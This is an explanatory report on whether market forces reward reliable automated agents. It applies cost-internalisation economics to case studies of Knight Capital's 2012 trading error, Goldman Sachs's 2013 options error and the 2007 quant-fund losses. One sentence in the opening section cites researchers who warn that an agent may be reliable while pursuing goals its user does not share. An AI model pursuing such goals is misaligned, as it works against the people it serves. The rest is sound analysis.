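# Do markets reward firms whose automated agents fail less often?

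## How a market could reward reliability, and how failure costs escape the firm

An automated agent is software that takes actions with real effects without a person approving each one. Such programs trade shares, drive taxis, edit company databases and answer customers. When one fails, the loss often falls on someone other than the company whose software failed. For example, a customer may act on wrong advice, a business may lose a day's sales, or a pedestrian may be hurt.

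The company may be a developer, which builds the model or system, a deployer, which uses it in its own business, or both. The internalised cost is the part of a loss that the responsible company ends up paying, directly or through lost business, fines, damages or insurance premiums. The externalised cost is the part that customers and third parties bear without compensation. A third party is someone who does not sell, operate or buy the agent.

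Market discipline is the pressure to avoid failures that comes from customers, investors, lenders and insurers acting in their own interest. It can work through foresight, when managers expect a cost and spend money to avoid it. It can also work without foresight, through what economists call selection, when firms with expensive failures shrink or close while others grow. Both mechanisms depend on the costs of failure being internalised, meaning that the firm bears them, because losses that never reach the firm don't affect its managers' plans or slow its growth.

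### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently an agent does what its operator intended, and the usual measures of it are how often and how badly the agent fails. The engineers' association IEEE distinguishes reliability, which concerns a system's intended function, from safety, which concerns the unintended harm it causes. A safety engineer with nearly 40 years in the field, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces its chemicals while polluting its surroundings. The engineer also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

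The distinction between reliability and safety matters because customers pay for the intended function. An agent that sends a million unwanted messages exactly as instructed is reliable, and its buyer has no reason to complain. Evidence that customers reward reliability therefore doesn't by itself show that they reward safety, especially the safety of people who aren't part of the sale.

The words "reliability" and "safety" overlap more in research on AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency (whether the same task comes out the same way twice), robustness (to rephrased instructions or broken tools), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (only whether the damage from failures stays bounded). Their safety score is one minus the product of a violation's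 probability and its average severity. They leave it out of the overall reliability average because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise could still average well. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

### What a failure can cost the firm

A failure can reach the firm's accounts through several channels:

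- The firm's own losses, such as money the agent spends by mistake, repairs and staff time. The US trading firm Knight Capital lost its own money this way in 2012.
- Lost customers, or customers who stay and demand a lower price.
- The share price, which falls if investors now expect less profit. New capital then costs more.
- Insurance premiums. An insurer can also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover, and the next such loss is then the firm's own.
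- Damages and settlements.
- Fines.

Adding lost customers, damages and fines to the fall in a firm's share price would count the same money twice, because the price reflects investors' estimate of all future profits and so already includes the losses they expect. The reputational loss is the fall in the firm's value that remains after subtracting direct costs, fines and damages. Fines usually go to the state, so a firm can pay heavily for a failure while its victims get nothing. This matters a good deal to the victims, but it doesn't change the firm's incentives, which depend only on the total it pays.

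### The firm's choice as a formula

Suppose a firm spends x a year on prevention, which might mean testing, monitoring or human checks. Let p(x) be the number of failures it expects in a year. This number falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys less than the one before. Each failure costs the firm F and costs everyone else H, and a share s of H finds its way back to the firm. The firm then chooses x to minimise

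x + p(x) · (F + s · H)

while society as a whole would count all the losses and minimise

x + p(x) · (F + H).

The formula adapts one from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), where x is the cost of taking care and p(x) is the probability of a single accident. The efficient level of care minimises x plus p(x) times the loss. In both versions, it is worth raising x until the last dollar of prevention avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. A firm with s below 1 counts fewer dollars of loss, so it stops earlier, even if it is neither reckless nor ignorant. Formal models of AI safety investment build on the same trade-off.

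A hypothetical firm's agent performs a million tasks a year and fails once in every 10,000, or 100 times a year. Each failure costs $50,000 in total.

| Who bears the loss | Per failure | Per year | Saved by halving failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $10,000 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Its customers | $30,000 | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Third parties | $10,000 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
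| Everyone | $50,000 | $5.0 million | $2.5 million |

Halving the failures would cost the firm $1.5 million a year and save society $2.5 million. If none of the others' losses return to the firm, it saves only $0.5 million and is $1.0 million a year worse off. If all of the customers' losses return, it saves $2.0 million and the investment pays. The firm breaks even when two thirds of the customers' losses return. When none of the losses return, market selection also works against a firm that halves its failures anyway, because it carries $1.0 million a year in extra net costs that a careless competitor does not.

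The third parties' losses don't change the decision in this example, but they would if halving the failures cost $2.2 million. Society would still come out ahead at that cost, but the firm would decline even if it bore all of its customers' losses.

Even if no customer sues, customers' losses can affect a firm through the price it can charge. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, the expected customer loss is $3 per task. Halving the failure rate removes $1.50 of that loss, so a customer who knew about the improvement would pay up to $1.50 more per task, or $1.5 million over a million tasks. The firm's own loss also depends on whether it developed the agent or bought it to deploy. A deployer that bought its agent bears the $10,000 loss directly. For the developer, that is a customer's loss, and it affects the developer only if the deployer leaves, sues or bargains down the price.

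The formula simplifies by treating p(x) as known, but the Communications of the ACM column reports that, in hundreds of accident investigations its author examined, virtually every system had a risk assessment showing that the accident would not happen. The example also simplifies by giving every failure the same cost. With AI agents, most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field. Ninety-nine failures at $1,000 and one at $4.9 million add up to almost exactly the same yearly total as in the table, but they pose a very different problem for a small firm.

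### Can customers see the difference?

The customer who pays $1.50 more per task has to know that the agent fails less often. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when buyers cannot tell. In his used-car example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, all cars sell at the same price, p. Owners keep the cars they value above p, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer. As a result, nobody buys at any price.

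Markets for automated agents have not collapsed in this way, but a milder part of Akerlof's argument still applies. When buyers judge sellers by the average of a group, the returns to quality go mostly to the group rather than to the seller that improved. Suppose ten equal vendors each sell a million tasks a year, and customers know only the average failure rate. If one vendor halves its failures, the average falls by 5% and customers will pay all ten vendors 15 cents more per task. The vendor that improved collects $150,000 of the extra $1.5 million a year, and its competitors get the rest.

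A customer can hardly tell the better product from the worse one by its own experience. If it hands over 10,000 tasks a year, it can expect, on average, one failure from the worse product and half a failure from the better one. The chance of a year without any failure is about 37% with the worse product and 61% with the better. Published tests help only somewhat. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, five times. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would most likely not appear in those 825 runs.

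They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose, with similar results across the three companies. This is what one would expect if buyers cannot see reliability and so do not pay for it, or if nobody yet knew how to do much better. However, the newest models broke rules markedly less often in simulated customer service, and their stated confidence had become more accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that developers had worked on both.

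Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. Licensing certifies minimum skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, because they know whom to stop buying from.

### Is the repeat business worth more than cheating?

Retaliation by customers hurts a firm only if it has something to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that there are no courts, and that customers know which firm made each product, share everything they know freely and never forget. Even with such well-informed customers, a firm will always promise high quality and deliver low if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good quality, because future sales then bring no profit above cost and the firm loses nothing when they vanish. It keeps its promise only if the present value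 of the profits it would forfeit exceeds the one-time gain from breaking it. The price therefore has to stay some way above the costs the firm could recover by closing down. Money sunk into a brand, or into equipment with no resale value, similarly serves as collateral that the firm forfeits when its customers leave.

In the worked example, suppose customers already pay for the lower failure rate. A firm that secretly drops the extra prevention saves $1.5 million a year but bears $0.5 million more in losses itself, so it gains $1.0 million a year. If the interest rate is 5% and all customers find out after one year and leave for good, the firm keeps the extra prevention if the business earns it more than $50,000 a year above what it could earn elsewhere. If customers take five years to find out, the threshold rises to about $276,000. Customers take longer to notice rare failures, so the threshold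 is likely to be high for the failures that matter most.

The mechanism fails when everyone knows in advance which period will be the firm's last, because the firm then has no later sales to protect. A company close to bankruptcy is in roughly that position. Growth strengthens the mechanism. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting demand to rise needs a smaller margin to stay honest, so AI companies should have more reason to keep their agents reliable while their sales are growing. The mechanism doesn't protect third parties such as pedestrians, because they have no purchases to withhold.

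### Can the firm pay?

A firm bears the cost of harm to third parties mainly through legal liability, and it can't pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

Suppose this firm has a 10% chance of the accident, and a $2,500 precaution would cut that to 5%. The precaution is worth buying because it avoids $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm owes for any accident it causes, but it has only $30,000 to lose. The precaution therefore saves it 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, and the firm doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes nothing if it took proper care. The precaution then removes the whole 10% risk of losing $30,000, which is worth $3,000, so the firm buys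 it. Shavell proved more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence, though a firm with few enough assets will be careless under either rule.

This matters most for rare, very large failures. If a firm with $1 million in assets causes the $4.9 million failure described above, its victims bear about four fifths of the loss, even if a court holds the firm liable for all of it.

Such a firm also has little reason to insure. If the owner of $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for car owners. The firm then has to pay for the expected harm through its premium, and takes that into account when deciding whether to run the activity at all. In the model, the firm also takes efficient care if its premium depends on its precautions.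 But if the insurer cannot observe those precautions, a fully insured firm takes no care at all, and the requirement makes things worse. Shavell thought that insurers could check safety devices fairly easily but would struggle to judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. The testing and monitoring of an AI agent could be either easy or hard for an insurer to check.

Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such rules can also shut out firms with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile.

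### How researchers measure the reaction of investors

The usual tool for testing whether investors punish failure is the event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return one would have expected from the wider market. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the procedure. The researcher fixes an event window, often the day of the announcement and the day after. From an earlier stretch of trading, perhaps 120 days, they estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

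expected return = α + β · market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1% on the day, the share should fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 3.2%, the abnormal return is −2%, which is a loss of $20 million for a company worth $1 billion. If the fine and damages come to $2 million, the remaining $18 million is the reputational loss. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over the days in the window, averages the totals across many firms and tests whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

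MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good news and −0.68% for bad news, each many times its standard error.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that when British financial regulators fined firms, the reputational loss averaged almost nine times the fine. This loss appeared only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Where it had hurt third parties, the share price if anything rose slightly. In the formula, s may be well above zero for customers and close to zero for strangers, at least for financial misconduct, which differs from software failure. The three concluded in a VoxEU column that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties.

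Britain suited the study because the whole enforcement process there involves a single public announcement, according to its 2017 version. With most failures, news leaks out beforehand, the date is uncertain, or the firm reports its earnings in the same week. In MacKinlay's sample, the companies with bad news lost 0.86% over the 20 days before they announced it.

The small number of events is a worse problem. If a share's daily abnormal return typically varies by 2% and a failure reduces the firm's value by 2%, a study of one such event has a 17% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 99% for a study of 20. Serious failures of AI agents at listed companies are few, and many of those companies are very large. A $1 billion loss is 0.05% of a company worth $2 trillion, far below the normal daily variation in its share price. A finding of no effect is therefore hard to interpret. Investors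 may have expected the failure, judged that its costs would fall on others, or reacted too weakly for the test to detect.

The method works only for companies whose shares trade, and it does not show whether the firm later failed less often. It measures the shareholders' loss, so the $30,000 that a customer loses in the worked example lowers the share price only to the extent that investors expect the customer, a court or a regulator to make the firm pay for it.

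## Knight Capital in 2012: a trading error and who paid for it

Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that uses its own money to buy shares from people who want to sell and sells shares to people who want to buy. In 2011 and 2012 it took part in about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its chief executive told Congress in June 2012 that it traded more than $24 billion of shares a day (Joyce, 2012). Most of its trades were for small investors, whose brokers, such as TD Ameritrade, Fidelity and E*Trade, passed their orders to Knight.

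For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, six weeks after that testimony, Knight's software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. That loss is F in the formula from the previous section. If the prospect of losing its own money is enough to make a firm careful, a possible loss of this size should have made Knight very careful.

### From one missed server to four million trades

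The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The fault was in SMARS, an order router that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges.

SMARS contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter tracked the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

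In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared to launch a Retail Liquidity Program for small investors' orders. The SEC approved it on 3 July for a start on 1 August, which gave brokers four weeks. The exchange meant the programme partly to take business away from Knight, according to Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, so Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. The SEC's order doesn't blame haste for what followed:

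1. Knight wrote new code for the programme and reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. It meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time.
2. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.
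4. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were full.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started running on those as well.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012), a Reuters story in Arab News, reports that it took about 10 minutes to establish that the orders came from Knight, and another 10 for Knight to find the source.

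### The missing controls, and a rule that already required them

The SEC's list of what Knight lacked is long, and most of the items are ordinary:

- a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, or any procedure for halting SMARS when it misbehaved;
- a price limit that covered these orders (Knight had one, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened);
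- a link between position limits and the sending of orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop anything;
- automatic alerts from the main risk monitor, which depended on a person watching the screen and remembering the limits, and which ran late when trading was heavy;
- written procedures for installing code in SMARS, although other groups at Knight had them;
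- guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. If such checks had cost $100,000 a year, they would have paid for themselves by removing a 1-in-4,600 yearly risk of a $461 million loss. Weak incentives therefore can't explain why Knight did without them. The better explanation is that the firm didn't know the risk existed. Its reviews never considered that SMARS might malfunction.

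Knight had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It had borne the loss itself, as the theory of market discipline requires, yet it learned only how to prevent a repeat of the same accident.

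Regulation had not prevented the failure either. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it took effect on 14 July 2011, more than a year before the failure. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed a preset capital limit. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

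Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm complied with the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking which ones were missing. In the certificate he signed in March 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, wording that the SEC attributed to a drafting error. The rule relied on each firm to judge its own controls, so it had the same weakness as Knight's own incentives, since both depended on what Knight thought could go wrong.

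Knight became the first firm that the SEC charged under the rule. It paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013.

### Other traders gained and lost

Knight's erroneous orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the stocks, and Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading in each during the 45 minutes. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50, rose above $14 and that Harley-Davidson fell by 12%.

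The SEC found that some market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Someone who bought Harley-Davidson shares at the low did well, while someone who sold them in the same minutes did badly. Those trades stood, but the NYSE later cancelled the most extreme trades in Wizzard. The SEC did not give a total for either group's losses or gains.

Every trade has two sides, so Knight's trading loss was, before fees, a gain for the people who sold to it at too high a price or bought from it at too low a price. Outsiders as a group gained hundreds of millions of dollars, although some of them lost money and were not compensated. The case is unusual because Knight lost more than society as a whole did, at least if we leave aside any damage to confidence in the market. By contrast, nobody gains when a customer's database is deleted or a pedestrian is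 injured. Knight is good evidence of what happens when a firm bears the losses from its own failure, but few failures of automated agents distribute losses in this way.

### What the shareholders lost

At the end of June 2012, Knight had $1,497 million of shareholders' equity but only $365 million in cash, according to Knight Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2012). The loss equaled about 31% of the equity and exceeded the cash. Knight still had positive equity, but it needed new money within days to keep trading.

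On 6 August, six investors paid $400 million for preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, giving them 73% of the company. According to Fox Business' *Knight to Resume Full Market-Making Duties on Monday*, the investment bank Jefferies took 22.8%, the private equity firm Blackstone and the rival market maker Getco 16% each, TD Ameritrade, one of Knight's largest customers, 7.3%, and the brokerages Stifel and Stephens 5.5% each. A source told Reuters that the hedge fund Citadel had offered $500 million for less than 20% of Knight and a majority of its currency-trading platform. Knight replied that the $400 million deal was the best and only alternative.

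In its quarterly results, Knight Capital (2012) put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. After tax, the cost was $2.46 a share, or about $298 million. Lower tax bills covered the other $163 million. This doesn't much distort the firm's choice of how much to spend on prevention, because that spending reduces taxes too.

Knight's share price gives an estimate of its reputational loss. The shares closed at $10.33 on the day before the failure and at $3.06 on 7 August, the day after the rescue, so the 97.8 million existing shares lost about $710 million in value. That figure overstates the fall in the value of the business because it leaves out the rescuers' right to about 267 million new shares. With those included, the market valued the company at $1,116 million, of which $400 million was the rescuers' own cash. The old business was then worth $716 million,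 or $294 million less than before the failure. This is close to the $298 million loss, which suggests that little of the fall came from damage to Knight's reputation.

The value of the business thus fell by almost exactly the after-tax trading loss, leaving no further loss to attribute to reputational damage. Existing shareholders lost about another $416 million because the rescuers paid $1.50 each for shares worth $3.06.

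This calculation is rough because it treats the preferred shares as ordinary ones, makes no adjustment for the wider market and relies on one day's closing price. If that price had been 50 cents lower, the calculation would have shown a reputational loss of about $180 million. If Knight's reputational loss had been almost nine times its fine, the British average, it would have been about $108 million, and the calculation is too rough to rule that out.

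Two other figures in the accounts are easy to misread. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Associated Press, 2012) reported a quarterly loss of $764.3 million. Nearly half of this, $373.4 million, was the accounting value of the discount to the rescuers, which passed from the old shareholders to the new ones without leaving the company. The same story attributed a $143 million charge to Knight's weaker brand and competitive position. Knight assigned $131.1 million of that charge to the division that served large institutions, mainly for the bond and asset-management businesses, and only $11.9 million to market making, where the error had occurred.

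Knight lost its independence in July 2013, when it combined with Getco to form KCG Holdings. Four years later, the trading firm Virtu bought KCG for about $1.4 billion, as reported in Mondo Visione's *Virtu Financial Completes Acquisition Of KCG Holdings* (2017).

### Customers left for days

On the day of the failure, Knight told clients to send their orders elsewhere. By the next day, E*Trade and Vanguard had stopped using it, and TD Ameritrade was running tests before sending it any orders. ABI's *Knight Capital Considers Bankruptcy Asset Sale of Fox Business* also names Scottrade, Fidelity and Pershing among the firms that suspended their orders. About a third of Fidelity's orders went through Knight, according to Rexrode.

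Most of the customers that had left Knight soon came back. TD Ameritrade and Scottrade returned on Friday 3 August, two days after the failure, while Vanguard and Fidelity stayed away, according to a Reuters story that Equipo Nizkor reposted. Vanguard and E*Trade returned on Monday 6 August, the day of the rescue. Knight's share of market making in Apple stock fell from 20% to 2% by midday on Friday and was back at 19.4% on Monday. The NYSE moved Knight's special market-making duties in about 680 stocks to Getco on 6 August and returned them a week later.

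The monthly figures show a deeper fall and a quick recovery. Fortune reported that Knight's overall volume fell by just over a third in August, while the whole market's fell by just under 10%. Volume in Knight Match, a private trading venue that high-frequency traders favoured, fell by 44%. In September, Knight's market-making volume rose by 55.3% to $19.4 billion a day, according to The TRADE's *Knight Capital’s algo trading unit rebounds after loss* (2012). Volume in Knight Direct, which gave institutions access to trading algorithms, rose by 81.8% and passed its level of a year earlier.

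By September, Knight's market making was back to where it had been just before the failure. It averaged $16.7 billion a day over the whole quarter, which implies about $19 billion a day in July. September's figure was still 29.4% below the year before, but that shortfall already existed in July, so it does not show lasting damage from the failure.

The customers who stayed did not get a lower price either, as far as the accounts show. Excluding the loss of 1 August, Knight earned 1.04 cents on every $100 of US shares it traded in that quarter, the same as a year earlier.

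If the customers had stayed and Knight's August volume had fallen only as much as the market's, it would have traded about $104 billion more that month, bringing in another $11 million at its usual margin. The institutional division may have lost more. Its revenue for the quarter was $43.7 million lower than a year earlier, which Joyce blamed on both a pullback by clients and weak trading generally. Even if the failure caused all of that drop and all of August's fall in market making, the two businesses would have lost about $59 million in revenue.

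| Source of the cost | Amount before tax |
|---|---|
| The erroneous trades and related expenses | $461 million |
| The discount to the rescuers | $373 million |
| Revenue lost when customers left | $11–59 million |
| The SEC's penalty | $12 million |

Most of the punishment therefore came from the trading losses and the terms demanded by the investors who supplied emergency capital. Those terms were a form of market discipline, but they reflected how little time Knight had as well as how unreliable its software was. The same error would have cost shareholders much less at a firm with a billion dollars in cash. The SEC penalized Knight 14 months later, when the rescuers and Getco's former owners held much of the company, so the penalty fell largely on people who had not owned Knight when the failure occurred.

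The customers seem to have forgiven Knight more than they disciplined it, though they had less to forgive than one would think from the headlines. Knight told them that the error had not harmed its clients, and the unwanted shares were in Knight's own account. Brokers had to fear only that the software would fail again or that Knight would go bankrupt while handling their orders. Knight removed the software, and the rescue addressed the risk of bankruptcy. TD Ameritrade resumed sending orders before the rescue, but it also became one of the rescuers.

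A former TD Ameritrade employee told The New York Times (2012) that large brokers would probably find other firms to trade with, while smaller brokers might struggle. Klein and Leffler's model relies on disappointed customers leaving for good, but most of Knight's large customers came back after two to five days. A year later, KCG, the company formed by Knight's merger with Getco, handled about 14% of US share volume. Finance Magnates' *KCG Reports Q3 Results, Record Market Share of Volumes* (2013) called this a record, although it included Getco's trading.

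### Who bears the loss when a trade is an obvious mistake

Knight would have lost far less if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. Under the rule on "clearly erroneous" trades, an exchange can cancel a trade if its price was too far from the market. The firm that made the mistake then gets its money back, and the other side loses its gain.

Before 2010, exchanges had wide discretion over where to draw the line. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, they chose 60% and voided 20,761 trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Traders could not know in advance which trades would stand. In response, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, proposed fixed thresholds. The SEC approved FINRA's version in the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed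 Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), and the exchanges' matching rules on the same day. Where no trading halt applied, these were the thresholds during normal hours:

| Stocks affected within five minutes | Distance from the reference price at which a trade could be cancelled |
|---|---|
| One to four | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above that |
| Five to 19 | 10% |
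| 20 or more | 30% |

Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold for cancelling trades applied. The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price (Los Angeles Times, *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares*, 2012).

Suppose the reference price of a share is $20. If Knight bought it at $26, the exchange cancelled the trade and Knight lost nothing, but at $25.99 the trade stood and Knight had overpaid by $5.99. When an error affected more stocks, prices also had to move further before the exchanges would cancel trades. The price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks, and the exchanges would have cancelled trades at such prices if Knight's software had gone wrong in 19 stocks instead of 154.

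Cancelling a trade can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. A trader who sells shares to Knight at $26 may buy the same number elsewhere to stay balanced. If the exchange then cancels the sale, the trader is left with shares that are about to fall in price. Four firms, including Knight, raised this problem in comments on the 2010 proposal and wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. Knight had also argued for principles instead of fixed thresholds, which would have left room for judgement in a case like its own. On the afternoon of the failure, Joyce told the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, by phone that he hoped for some flexibility on erroneous trades, according to the Reuters story in Arab News.

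Knight got no such relief. Schapiro later said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market, as quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. She also said the failure had an "outsized impact" on the industry, and that firms were asking what would happen to them in a similar case.

### Goldman Sachs in 2013

A year later, on 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs introduced new software to match records of its own interest in trading options with its clients' orders. A configuration error turned these internal records into live orders priced at $1 each. The software sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). Circuit breakers were supposed to block so many messages, but an employee lifted several circuit breakers. Within minutes of the market opening, the orders had produced trades in about 1.5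 million contracts, covering 150 million shares.

Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost only $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, according to a Reuters report in The Star. The $462 million it avoided losing is almost exactly what Knight lost. Goldman also paid the SEC a $7 million penalty for breaking the market access rule.

Traders noticed the contrast at once. *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), by the brokerage Themis Trading, quoted the Wall Street Journal's report that the cancellations could hit a broad range of firms on the other side of the trades. Themis also suggested that the exchanges might have been more willing to help a large options customer, because options and other derivatives brought in more than half of their revenue while ordinary share trading had become a minor business.

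Themis offered no direct evidence for this, and the rules account for much of the difference. Options exchanges each had their own procedures in 2013, and their long-standing policy was to adjust the price of an erroneous trade where a stock exchange would cancel it, according to a Federal Register (2015) notice on a later rule change. Goldman's prices were also further from the market. A $1 order for an option worth several times as much is more clearly a mistake than most of Knight's trades, which were made within 30% of the opening price.

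The rule on erroneous trades greatly weakens a firm's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a $500 million error and can halve that chance. If the trades stand, halving it is worth $2.5 million a year to the firm. If exchanges cancel enough trades to reduce the loss to $38 million, it is worth $190,000 a year. The rule works like free insurance for the firm that makes the mistake, with the firms it trades with covering the loss.

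That doesn't show which treatment was better. Much of what Goldman's trading partners gave up was a windfall, and making a firm pay for windfalls gives it more reason to prevent errors than the harm to society justifies. The real harm was to firms that had already hedged their trades with Goldman, and neither the SEC nor the press estimated its size.

At both Knight and Goldman, new software sent unintended orders, and the SEC found that safer installation procedures would probably have prevented the error. Goldman had a year to learn from Knight's failure, and the market access rule had been in force for two years. Even so, the SEC found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and could not automatically stop orders once it passed its limit. Knight had lacked the same kind of control.

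## Which algorithmic trading firms survived, and why

Goldman Sachs repeated much of Knight's mistake and carried on trading, so one firm's fate is poor evidence of which kinds of firm survive. If competition favours reliable firms, those that make fewer and smaller errors should be more common among the survivors of a shakeout. Trading is a good industry in which to test this because firms bear most of the losses from their own errors and competition is intense.

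### The losses of August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds are private investment funds that use computer models to choose their trades. Many are "market-neutral", meaning they buy shares the model predicts will rise and sell short (sell borrowed shares) an equal value of those it predicts will fall, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market cancel out.

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds lost a great deal of money, although share prices overall hardly moved on the first two days of heavy losses. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund was down 8.7% so far that month. A Highbridge fund was down 18%, Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

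Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the winners, in proportion to how far each share strayed from the average:

weight of share i = −(1/N) · (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return on all N shares)

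The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, as more funds competed for the same trades. To keep earning what it had in 1998, a fund would have had to raise its leverage (its long and short positions together, divided by its own capital) from 2:1 to almost 9:1. At 8:1, the simulated fund had this week:

| August 2007 | Return on capital | Running total |
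|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% | −2.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% | −14.0% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% | −25.4% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% | −1.7% |

A fund that held its positions all week lost 1.7%, while a fund with identical software that had to close its positions on Thursday evening, because of its lenders or its own risk limits, lost 25%. The funds differed in how much credit they had and how long they were willing to tolerate losses.

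Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. To show that such losses don't require a bad model, Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. If one big fund abandons the strategy, all the others lose money.

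*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up using records of individual trades, found signs that some market makers made things worse by withdrawing from the market starting on 8 August. The losses put a number of managers out of business. Both papers call their conclusions tentative, and the fund database used in the first relies on voluntary reporting and omits many of the managers who made headlines.

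Most of these agents did not fail by this report's definition of reliability, because they traded as their operators intended. The operators had misjudged how many competitors held the same shares. The pattern returned in the COVID-19 sell-off. *Quant Bust 2020* (2020) reports that funds that bet on reversals lost heavily, while some that followed trends made money. In both episodes, a fund's losses depended more on its type of strategy than on the quality of its code.

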